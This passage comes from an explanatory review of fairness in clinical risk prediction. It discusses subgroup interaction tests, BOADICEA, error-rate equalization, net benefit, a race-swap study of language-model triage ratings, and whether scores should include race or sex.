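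More generally, if a group makes up a share q of the data, detecting an interaction as large as the feature's overall effect takes about 1/(q(1 − q)) times as much data as detecting the overall effect. For two equal groups this is four times, the figure that *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* cites for clinical trials. For a group that makes up 2% of the cases, as here, it is about 50 times.

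A non-significant test is weak evidence that the groups share a relative risk. If the estimate in the small group were 1.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to 2.65, which includes both 2 and 1, so the data would not rule out either relative risk. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that drug trials, too, are rarely large enough to detect interactions, so testing for them can give "a false sense of consistency".

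If a study was large enough, finding no difference between groups can still be evidence that any difference is small. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* says researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter. If the test had very high power to detect a difference of that size and found none, a difference that large is unlikely. Power calculated from the observed difference can't support this conclusion.

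### BOADICEA, an assumption stated openly

The widely used BOADICEA model predicts breast and ovarian cancer from family history, genes, breast density and other facts, such as how many children a woman has had. Its developers built it mostly on data from White women. *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models* (Ficorella, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the main ethnic groups in the UK. This version uses separate cancer rates and a separate mix of risk factors for each group. It also gives the polygenic score less weight in women of Asian or African ancestry, in whom the score predicts less well.

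For lifestyle, hormonal and reproductive factors, however, the model uses the same relative risks in every group because, according to Ficorella and colleagues, published studies show no convincing evidence of a difference. This is the relative version of the assumption, since the baseline rates still differ between groups.

For breast cancer they rely mainly on a review by Hurson, Ahearn and colleagues (2024), *Risk factors for breast cancer subtypes by race and ethnicity*. It covered 219 articles and found little or no evidence that relative risks differ substantially between groups. But its main question was whether risk factors act differently on different types of tumour, and its conclusions came from expert consensus, not a statistical test. Data on other groups were also limited, with White women supplying between 53% and 90% of the published estimates, depending on the risk factor.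 For smoking, there were too few studies of Black, Asian or Hispanic women to compare tumour types. Hurson and colleagues call for larger studies to rule out differences.

However, *A multi-ethnic breast cancer case–control study in New Zealand* (Jeffreys, McKenzie and colleagues, 2012) compared Māori, Pacific and other women and reported evidence of differing risk patterns. Ficorella and colleagues note that single-country studies are hard to compare because their methods are very different.

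The BOADICEA paper also contains a sensitivity analysis, but it cannot show whether relative risks differ by ethnicity, because it compares two sets of predictions that use the same relative risks. The developers had taken the mix of risk factors in non-White groups from UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than average, and they wanted to know whether this distorted the results. They predicted ten-year breast cancer risks in a Swedish cohort twice, once with the model's usual mix of risk factors and once with the mix among White women in UK Biobank. The median difference was 0.07 percentage points, which suggests that using UK Biobank's volunteers distorts the predictions little, at least for White women.

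The developers tested whether breast density carries the same risk in every ethnic group by adding an interaction between density and ethnicity to a model fitted to American screening data. The p-value for the interaction was 0.12 for women under 50 and 0.053 for older women. The estimates for Asian, Black and Mixed women had wide confidence intervals. The developers concluded that they could use the same relative risks for everyone, but a p-value of 0.053 from such imprecise data is, if anything, weak evidence of a difference.

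Using one set of relative risks may still have been the best choice available. In a group with 60 cases, a separate estimate could easily be further from the truth than the estimate from White women. UK Biobank could not have settled the question either, because it supplied 235,843 White women but only 4,352 Black and 937 East Asian women. If 3% of each group developed breast cancer, there would be about 130 cases among the Black women and 28 among the East Asian women.

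The assumption matters because guidelines use the model's risk estimates. English guidelines class a woman as at moderate or high risk if her lifetime breast cancer risk is 17% or more. Using every predictor except family history and tests for rare gene variants, the model places about 20% of White women at or above that threshold, compared with 5% of Black women and just under 4% of Asian women. Most of this difference comes from lower cancer rates among Black and Asian women and a polygenic score that is weaker for them. But if some risk factors raise risk more in these groups, the model will place too few of their women at or above the threshold. Ficorella and colleagues say the new version still needs validation in large prospective studies of non-White women.

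### Searching for groups that nobody named in advance

The tests so far require someone to choose the groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) describes an "unfairness tree" that searches the data for miscalibrated groups. For each recorded characteristic, such as age, the program sorts patients from lowest to highest and compares the cumulative share of all deaths with the cumulative share of all predicted deaths. If the score is calibrated at every age, the two shares rise together. The program splits the patients on the characteristic with the most statistically significant gap, then repeats the search within each part, up to five times.

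In simulations with 1,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated score, the program made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The program found the characteristics responsible for miscalibration in 92% of runs when the score inflated some patients' odds by up to 65%, but in 6% of runs when the inflation was at most 13%.

Neher and Wolfson then tested the method on 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s, using six models that predict death within 30 days. All six looked well calibrated overall. Yet one of the most detailed models underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It also overestimated the risk of 5,993 American patients with less severe heart attacks. Most of the groups the method found were defined by three or more characteristics, so checking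 by age or sex alone would have missed them.

The search tests one characteristic at a time, so it can miss errors that show up only when characteristics are combined. In the example with the uninformative feature, the group-blind score predicts the right number of cases in each group, and also among patients with and without the feature. The running totals would match at the first step and the program would usually stop there, although the score is wrong for everybody. Neher and Wolfson also describe the groups it finds as exploratory and say that miscalibration is not in itself unfairness. It may only mean that the model lacks a useful feature.

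Large audits take the opposite approach and check a long list of groups. *KAISEN* compared error rates across 15 patient attributes for 16 diseases, all in simulated data. Since error rates can differ even when the mapping is shared, its gaps do not test the assumption, but they show how much such audits depend on small groups. For each attribute, it calculated the smallest gap that it had an 80% chance of detecting:

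2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n),

where n is the number of cases in the smallest category.

| Attribute | Average gap in error rates | Cases in the smallest category | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

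Race had a larger gap than food security but reached significance less often, because its smallest category had so few cases. Age never reached significance, but its gap would have had to be about three times as large for the audit to detect it reliably. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed gap was smaller than the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect.

*KAISEN* also tested a diagnostic meant to determine whether a gap came from misleading features or from errors in the recorded outcome. It was right in all 144 controlled cases when the researchers gave it the correct list of potentially misleading features, which nobody has for real records. When they gave it the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases in which the features caused the gap, and it produced no warning.

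### Swapping the race in a case description

Language models take a written description instead of a table of features, so researchers can also test them by changing only the stated race or sex and checking whether the answer changes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did this in October 2026 with 120 real emergency cases. They changed "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five open-weight models rated the urgency of each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

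When the models answered individually, the swap changed the rating in 6% to 11% of comparisons. Most of these changes rated the Black version more urgent, by between about 2 to 1 and 9 to 1 depending on the model. The researchers then had teams of five copies of a model discuss each case and agree on a rating, using four arrangements for who could see whose answers. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the Black version was rated more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, which is equivalent to moving 2 to 7 of every 100 patients up one level.

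Telling the model that made the final decision to ignore race, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already reflected race. Telling every model to guard against stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the description at every stage closes the gap by definition, and doing so hardly changed accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a safe system must give the same decision whichever race the description states. They expect the objection that more urgent care for Black patients is harmless, and reply that it draws limited resources towards one group because of identity and not need. This assumes that the two patients' needs are the same, which is the shared mapping again, with the written description as X. If the mapping is not shared, a calibrated estimate of risk should change when the race changes,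 by

P(Y=1 | X, Black) − P(Y=1 | X, White).

A score should stay the same when the patient's group is swapped only if the feature carries the same risk in both groups. In pooled hospital figures on pulse oximeters, the chance of dangerously low oxygen at a reading of 94% was about 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients. A model that accounted for this difference would fail the swap test, and one that ignored it would pass.

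The length of the description also matters, because the less it includes, the more information race can add about what is missing. In one case that the paper prints in full, the patient has a fever two days after a procedure and once had a sudden cardiac arrest, but the text gives no temperature, blood pressure or oxygen level.

The study's accuracy check cannot show whether the changes were justified. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the ratings with the level recorded at the hospital and found about equal accuracy for the Black and White versions. But they compared both versions with the same recorded level, which assumes that the right level is the same for both. The recorded level is also a human judgement, which could vary with the patient's race.

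Judging such a change requires data on what later happened to real Black and White patients with matching descriptions, such as how many needed intensive care. These outcomes would show whether the model's change has the right direction and size for that complaint. The change in estimated risk would also have to be large enough to alter what doctors should do, and in a crowded emergency department, giving one patient higher priority lowers another's.

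The pattern in this study does not seem to reflect medical knowledge. The models also rated the Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent than the White version in nearly every combination, and they tended to order more tests, scans and pain relief for the Black version too. Real differences in risk would vary with the complaint and would sometimes make the White version more urgent. Race appeared in only 12 of the 23,021 explanations that two of the models generated for their ratings, and never in a case where the swap had changed the team's decision. The models were therefore probably responding to the label without a good medical reason, though the swap alone would not have been enough to show this.

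To test the effect of sex, Wang and colleagues used 118 cases that they describe as sex-invariant, and found no difference in the teams' final decisions. Using such cases makes a swap test much easier to interpret, provided that clinical data, and not only the researchers' judgement, show that the risk is the same for both sexes. A man and a woman with the same lower abdominal pain would be a bad choice, since only the woman could have an ectopic pregnancy.

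## What happens to patients when a score is made to have equal error rates?

If a score misses more cases in one group than in another, its developer can force the error rates to be equal. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, researchers in clinical prediction most often define fairness as equal true positive rates or equalized odds. But error rates can differ even when every risk estimate is correct. In that case, the developer can equalize them only by changing some of the correct estimates or having doctors start treatment at a different risk level in each group. Error rates alone do not show whether this helps or harms patients, because they do not measure how much good or harm the treatment does.

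### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the good and the harm on one scale. For N patients and a treatment threshold t,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last fraction is the weight of an unnecessary treatment. At the 5% threshold for statins, it is 1/19.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are considering a statin. In both groups, people with a certain set of features have a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and everyone else has a 2% risk. The score gives each person their correct risk. Group 1 has 200 high-risk people and group 2 has 500. At a threshold of 5%, doctors treat only the high-risk people. Group 1 has 24 true positives and 176 false positives, so the net benefit per 1,000 people is 24 − 176/19, or 14.7. This is as good as treating 14.7 future cases and nobody else. Group 2 has 60 true positives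 and 440 false positives, so its net benefit is 36.8.

The same calculation can count heart attacks and strokes. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, assume that a statin lowers everyone's risk by 27.5%. Statins would then prevent 6.6 of the 24 events among the 200 treated people in group 1. A threshold of 5% implies that the drug's harms to them are as bad as 2.75 events, so the net gain is about 3.9 events.

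To see why one threshold is best for both groups, consider what one treated patient with a real risk r adds to the total:

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t).

The expected net benefit of treating a patient is positive if the patient's risk is above the threshold t and negative if it is below. Doctors therefore maximize net benefit by treating everyone above t and nobody below it. Neither the patient's group nor the group's base rate appears in the formula. The argument requires the score to be calibrated within each group, and treatment to have the same benefits and harms in each.

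### Different thresholds and coin tosses

In the statin example, the best possible decisions give the two groups very different error rates. The score catches 60% of future cases in group 1 and 86% in group 2, with false positive rates of 18% and 47%, respectively.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a way to equalize error rates by changing treatment decisions without changing the scores. Each group has two thresholds. Doctors treat everyone above the upper threshold and nobody below the lower one, and use a weighted coin toss to decide whether to treat each patient in between. Moving a single threshold can usually equalize the true positive rates, but it also changes the false positive rates. The coin toss makes decisions less accurate in one or both groups, so that both groups end up with the same true positive and false positive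 rates.

| | Group 1, one threshold | Group 2, one threshold | Group 1, equal error rates | Group 2, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, of those at 12% risk | 200 of 200 | 500 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 408 of 500 |
| Treated, of those at 2% risk | 0 of 800 | 0 of 500 | 200 of 800 | 0 of 500 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 47% | 39% | 39% |
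| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 14.7 | 36.8 | 8.4 | 30.1 |

The last two columns show the best result this method can achieve here, and both groups are worse off. In group 1, 200 people take a statin for a 2% risk. In group 2, 92 people with a 12% risk go without one because of a coin toss. Equalizing only the true positive rates could be even worse. To raise group 1's rate to 86%, doctors would have to treat 514 of its low-risk people. The group's net benefit would fall to −1.5, so it would be better off with no statins.

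The score stays calibrated under this method, but it no longer fully determines who gets treatment. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that everyone between the two thresholds has the same chance of treatment, whatever their score, and that two people with almost the same score can have quite different chances if a threshold falls between them.

### Random noise

A developer who wants to keep the score calibrated can add noise by replacing a random share of the better-predicted group's scores with that group's base rate, as in *On Fairness and Calibration*.

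In the statin example, future cases have an average score of 8% in group 1 and 10.6% in group 2. Giving 72% of group 2 a score of 7%, the group's base rate, would lower the average for its future cases to 8%. The score would still be calibrated, because these people have an average risk of 7%. But 7% is above the statin threshold, so doctors would treat 360 more people in group 2 whose own risk is 2%, and the group's net benefit would fall from 36.8 to 25.5. Its true positive rate would rise to 96%, even further from group 1's 60%, because the method equalizes average scores, not decisions at a threshold.

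The paper that proposed the method calls it unsatisfactory and predicts that most practitioners will object to withholding information about randomly chosen people, especially in health care.

### A penalty during training

The third method changes how the model learns. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for unequal errors, so that training minimizes

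prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups).

The gap is the difference between the groups' scores, measured separately among cases and non-cases. The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap.

Training can close the gap by pulling everyone's score towards the same number. Suppose the overall risk is 10% and the penalty moves each score halfway towards it. A patient with a 5% risk then gets a score of 7.5%, and a patient with a 30% risk gets 20%. This shifts the treatment thresholds without anyone deciding to, because doctors who treat from a score of 7.5% would be treating from a risk of 5%, and those who wait for a score of 20% would be waiting for a risk of 30%.

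### Early experiments on patient records

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested such penalties on three American databases: 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8 million from insurance claims and 26,170 from intensive care. The study used neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. It covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute (age, sex, or race and ethnicity), and tried six penalties at ten strengths each.

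With few exceptions, a stronger penalty for unequal errors made predictions worse in every group, including the groups it was supposed to help. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. In one case, the strongest penalty for unequal scores between readmitted men and women left a slightly larger gap than no penalty.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the AUC for predicting readmission among Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69, but the test set held only about 45 Black patients who returned to hospital within 30 days, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Pfohl and colleagues also note that their penalties may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by equalizing error rates, because training with a strict limit on the gap might lose less.

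Another experiment shows how far a penalty can move the real treatment threshold. Researchers refitted the older American heart risk equations to data on 25,619 people from six long-running studies, with and without a penalty for unequal errors at scores of 7.5% and 20%. The penalty narrowed the gap in false positive rates and hardly affected the ranking of patients (AUC 0.822, compared with 0.827 without it). But with the penalty, a score of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4% and a score of 20% to about 44%, compared with about 6% and 19% without it. The 44% estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its interval (33% to 54%) is well above 20%.

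The same researchers recalibrated the scores separately for Black women, other women, Black men and other men. Patients with a score of 7.5% then had a real risk of almost exactly 7.5% overall, but the gap in false negative rates widened. At 20%, recalibration made the scores worse for some groups, probably because so few people had a risk that high.

In the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues measured the loss in net benefit. They used insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken a statin, and considered treatment thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They first compared ordinary training with five alternatives: a separate model for each group, two penalties for unequal accuracy, and two methods that concentrate on whichever group the model predicts worst. Some alternatives gave some groups slightly more net benefit, but only because their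 scores were better calibrated near the threshold. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

The researchers then added a penalty for unequal error rates. A weak penalty did no harm and slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated everyone's risk. A strong penalty moved the scores towards the average risk, and net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, which would lead doctors to treat patients at the wrong level of risk. Adjusting the thresholds to compensate recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again, so in this experiment the strong penalty had equalized them largely through miscalibration.

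These results depend on the assumptions that statins reduce risk by the same proportion in every group and that insurance records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in each.

Developers who care about decisions at a particular threshold can also train a model for those decisions directly. Ordinary net benefit is hard to use in training because it jumps whenever a patient's score crosses the threshold. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smoothed version that avoids the jumps.

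### Narrowing a gap without helping anyone

Ordinary net benefit has a drawback for comparing groups. If doctors treat nobody, it is zero in every group, although treating nobody does more harm where the disease is common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore start from the share of the group that would stay well anyway:

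subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + e × (TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)),

where p is the base rate and e is the share of cases that treatment prevents. A group in which nobody needs treatment scores 1, and a group made up entirely of untreated cases scores 0.

They applied this to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, using models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years. Doctors would refer people with a risk of 15% or more to a lifestyle programme, which the researchers assumed would prevent 58% of cases.

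| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 9,801 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Programme guided by a score | 9,808 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

The score helped every group, and it helped Asian people most because diabetes was most common among them. The gap between White and Asian people shrank by 48 points. This score included ethnicity, and a version without it gave Asian people 32 points less. The researchers also simulated sending a random 5% of people to the programme. Both groups were worse off than with no programme, but the gap narrowed by 25 points, so the policy would have looked like an improvement to anyone who judged it only by the gap.

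Anderson and colleagues found that a clear gain in equal opportunity may make little difference to outcomes. The developers of UTICalc had replaced race with a history of urinary infection and the duration of the fever. Anderson and colleagues fed the old and new versions into a decision tree that followed each child from the catheter to antibiotics and recovery. Average expected utility, on a scale based on the costs of care, was 0.950 with both versions. The tree also recommended a catheter for nearly the same share of children, but some of the children were different. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one, while among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

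They conclude that the revision did not improve fairness in outcomes, but that conclusion may be too strong. The gap in expected utility between Black and other children fell from 0.015 to 0.007. They report a p-value of 0.44 for this change, which seems inconsistent with the standard deviation of 0.003 they also report. Because the utilities are based on costs to insurers and patients, they may also give too little weight to a child's pain or to a missed infection.

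### A case where fairness training improved calibration

Fairness training can also correct a badly calibrated model. In *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 men with prostate cancer, without using race as an input. Among men rated high-risk by the model without fairness training, Black men died sooner than the others, so the model was underestimating Black men's risk.

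The researchers tried two remedies. One penalizes differences between the groups' average predicted risk, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal error rates. The other focuses training on whichever group the model predicts least accurately. The table shows the average distance between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

| | Ordinary training | Penalty on average risk | Training for the worst-off group |
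|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52 | 47 | 30 |
| White | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Hispanic | 39 | 49 | 35 |
| Asian | 36 | 43 | 41 |

Both methods improved calibration for Black men and ranked them slightly more accurately against men of other groups. The penalty clearly worsened calibration for Hispanic and Asian men, while training for the worst-off group worsened it only for Asian men and, slightly, for White men. But an average error of 30 points is still very large, and none of these models could give a patient a usable probability of survival. Simply recalibrating the ordinary model might have helped more.

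The prostate and statin studies are compatible. When the same recorded features imply different risks in different groups, a score trained without group as an input can be miscalibrated, and a single score threshold then corresponds to a different risk in each group. A method that moves one group's scores in the right direction can improve decisions for that group because it improves calibration. But equalizing error rates is an unreliable way to improve calibration. In the earlier example with the uninformative feature, correcting the score widened the gap in error rates.

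### Unequal errors as a warning

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly because it creates an incentive to improve predictions. Suppose a bank predicts repayment well in one group and poorly in another. Under equalized odds, it must make worse decisions about the first group until it can predict the second group better. The bank loses money as a result, which gives it a reason to collect better data. This incentive works less well in medicine, because much of the harm falls on patients. In the statin example, 200 patients take an unnecessary drug and 92 miss a useful one.

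Unequal error rates can still be a sign that developers know too little about one group. In the example with the uninformative feature, the group-aware score passes a calibration check even though it catches 60% of the cases in group 1 and none in group 2. In the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, as a weakness of their own approach, that calibration can be a misleading notion of fairness if the model predicts poorly in some groups.

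The best response is to find out more about the patients in group 2. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) reports that if predictions are calibrated, more information always improves the selection rule based on them. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) finds that actively gathering information gives better results than equalizing errors by randomization. A clinic could, for example, order an extra blood test for patients whose records contain little information about their risk.

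However, a gap in error rates does not show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues prove that different situations, which may call for different ideas of fairness, can produce identical statistics for group, score and outcome. In the statin example, the gap arose because the groups had different mixes of patients, and making the right decisions required no more data. A gap is most useful as a warning when the main danger is missing a case. For this reason, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* checked false negative rates at a 5% threshold, alongside calibration.

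### When there are not enough places

The case for equal error rates is stronger in polar decisions, such as who gets into a care programme with limited places. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that in these decisions people with similar medical needs should have similar chances of getting a place, whatever their group. They base this on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity.

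In the example with the uninformative feature, each group has 1,000 patients and 100 future cases. Suppose a programme has 200 places for the two groups combined. If it ranks everyone by calibrated risk, all 200 places go to people in group 1 with a 30% risk, because everyone in group 2 has a score of 10%.

| How the 200 places are filled | Cases reached in group 1 | Cases reached in group 2 | Total |
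|---|---|---|---|
| Highest calibrated risk | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal true positive rates | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Highest risk, after finding an equally informative feature for group 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The allocation in the first row reaches as many cases as possible with the available data. But future cases in group 2 have no chance of a place, even though they need help no less, because nobody has recorded anything useful about them. That is a legitimate complaint, and calibration does not address it. Equal true positive rates would address it by giving 50 places to group 1 and 150 to group 2, but half as many cases would be reached. Better data would give both groups the same chance without that loss, though in practice a useful feature may not exist.

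Wang and colleagues consider the order of patients more important than calibration when places are limited, and write that a perfectly calibrated score could rank patients entirely wrongly. This overstates the problem, because patients with a higher calibrated score have a higher risk on average. But a calibrated score can fail to distinguish between patients within one group, as it does here.

They propose taking a patient from one group who falls ill and a patient from the other group who falls ill later or not at all, then measuring how often the score ranks the first patient as higher risk. They tested this measure on cardiovascular scores and report differences between groups that existing measures had missed. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, similarly separate ranking within a group from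 ranking against the whole population.

But when there are few places, only the top of the ranking matters, so an average over all pairs of patients can mislead. In the example, a case from group 2 ranks above a non-case from group 1 84% of the time, while a case from group 1 ranks above a non-case from group 2 only 60% of the time. By this measure, the score seems to favour group 2, even though nobody in group 2 gets a place.

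A health service can also give priority to a disadvantaged group without equalizing error rates. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung cancer screening for 480,488 people in UK Biobank. Their model selected just under 5% of them at the usual risk threshold of 1.5%, and the researchers considered what would happen if the service could scan only 3% or 1% of people. They varied the thresholds separately for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else, and discarded any pair of thresholds if another pair gave more benefit both overall and to the most deprived.

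With a limit of 3%, the choice among these combinations changed overall benefit by at most 0.8 points per 10,000 people, but benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2 points. With a limit of 1%, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8. A service could therefore give the most deprived people considerably more help here with little loss of overall benefit. How much priority to give them is a value judgement, and setting the thresholds openly makes that judgement easier to see than a penalty inside the model would.

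## Should the score take the patient's race or sex into account?

If the same features carry different risks in two groups, a score that ignores the group is too high for some patients and too low for others. The direct correction is to include each patient's group in the model. PREVENT does this for sex, with one equation for women and another for men, but its developers deliberately left out race. Whether other developers should make the same choices depends on how much including the group improves the score's predictions and on what doctors use the score for.

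### Ways to put the group into a score

A group term corrects each group's baseline, and an interaction corrects the weight of one feature for each group. If many weights differ between groups, the developer can fit a separate model for each group. She can also leave the group out and measure whatever it stands in for. The table shows how many numbers a logistic regression with 12 features and four groups would have to estimate.

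| | What differs between groups | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind score | Nothing | 13 |
| Group-blind score with one more feature measured | Nothing | 14 |
| Group term | Baseline | 16 |
| Group term and one interaction | Baseline and one weight | 19 |
| Separate models | Baseline and every weight | 52 |

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single model with a group term can perform much worse than a separate model for each group. If a high test result always means disease in one group and never does in the other, a model with a group term still has only one weight for the result, so it cannot beat guessing in both groups at once. Two separate models would make no mistakes.

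They define the cost of coupling as the largest loss of accuracy, in any population, from using the best single model instead of the best separate model for each group. For yes-or-no rules based on a weighted sum, it is at least a quarter, so in some population the single rule's error rate is at least 25 percentage points higher. The loss is usually much smaller with real features. Diabetes, for example, raises the risk of heart disease in both sexes, though by different amounts, so a shared weight reduces accuracy less.

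Separate models need enough patients in every group. For small groups, Dwork and colleagues use transfer learning, which lets a group's model also learn from other groups' data. They tested the method on 47 public datasets, and it improved accuracy much more often than it reduced it. But the datasets did not come with race or sex marked as the feature to group people by, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no feature in each instead. The experiments support the method but do not show how much race or sex matters in medicine. Dwork and colleagues also say they do not know how finely a developer should divide people, for instance whether to divide them by race and sex together.

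### How a group-aware score can harm a group

Patients who tell a doctor their sex or race might expect a more accurate score in return. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this expectation into two conditions. First, each group should get predictions at least as accurate from a score that uses sex or race as from one that doesn't. Second, each group's own version of the score should be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's version, so that no group could get better predictions by lying about its sex or race.

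Ordinary training guarantees neither condition, because it minimizes error over all patients together. In their simplest example, a model predicts whether each of 101 people is ill, using only the person's sex and whether they are young or old.

| | People | Ill | Errors of the group-blind model | Errors with a term for sex and a term for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
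| Young men | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 101 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

The group-aware model raises the score for being young and for being female. This is right for young men and older women, but young women get both increases and so have the highest score, although none of them is ill. Total errors fall by half, but the error rate for young women rises from zero to 100%. Adding an interaction between age and sex would solve the problem.

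The same thing happened on a smaller scale in data on 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea. Adding terms for sex and age group reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, and helped women under 30 most. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. These increases amount to about three women and one man, so they would not mean much on their own.

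Stronger evidence comes from Suriyakumar and colleagues, who tested logistic regression with simple group terms on six clinical datasets. In four of them, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than with the group-blind model. They used a 10% significance level and tested several groups in each dataset, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. No method avoided the problem on every dataset. On one dataset, using separate models increased errors by 10% among HIV-positive patients over 30, presumably because the training data included few of them.

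They also tested the effect of using race in predictions for 2,066 intensive care patients whose kidneys had suddenly failed, about half of whom died in intensive care. Adding race and sex made predictions of death slightly more accurate overall but raised the error rate for Black men by 2.7 percentage points. Men whose race was recorded as "other" would have got more accurate predictions by reporting any different race. A separate model for Black men cut their error rate by 15.6 points, which suggests that the features had different weights for them and that adding a race term could not capture this. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the test data included only about 400 patients, divided among six groups.

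To remedy this, the developer only has to fit a group-blind model as well and compare the two models in each group. If one group does worse with the group-aware score, doctors can use the group-blind score for that group. However, confirming a small gain takes a lot of data. In the guarantee that Suriyakumar and colleagues derive, the number of patients needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many patients.

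### Better predictions, mostly the same decisions

Taking race or sex into account can make a score much better calibrated and still change few decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) showed this for race in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using a national survey of about 18,000 American adults. They first predicted diabetes from age and body mass index alone. Of everyone with a score of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but about 2% of the Asian adults with that score did. Of the White adults with a score of 2%, just under 1.5% had diabetes.

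Adding waist circumference, family history, income, insurance and several other features did not remove these errors, but adding race and ethnicity largely did. This is evidence against the idea that waist circumference could replace ethnicity in a diabetes score, though waist circumference is only a rough guide to fat around the organs.

To value the improvement, Coots and colleagues set the full cost of a screening test at 1, including the patient's time, and the benefit of finding a case at 70. The expected value of screening someone is then

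70 × risk − 1,

which is zero at a risk of about 1.4%. At a risk of 1.5% it is only 0.05. If a test costs $100, a person with that risk loses $5 on average by missing it, and a person with a 2% risk loses $40.

| | Same recommendation with either score | Average gain per person from the group-aware score, if a test costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
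| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

Most people's risk is far from the threshold, so a better estimate does not change what they should do. Those whose recommendation does change are mostly near the threshold, where testing and not testing are almost equally good. The gain averaged about $1.50 a person over the whole population. Coots and colleagues conclude that if using race causes harm, such as lower trust in doctors, the benefit may not justify it.

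The gain is also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. About one in six Asian adults gets a different recommendation from the group-aware score, and the change is worth nearly $50 to each of them. A health service might reasonably decide that this justifies asking patients their ethnicity, even if the average American gains almost nothing.

In their next study, *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) looked at three other diseases. They took an established score that used race and made a group-blind version by averaging each patient's risk over the four racial and ethnic groups, weighting each group by how common it is among people who share the patient's other features. Net benefit is given per 10,000 people.

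| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same decision with either score | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the group-blind score | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

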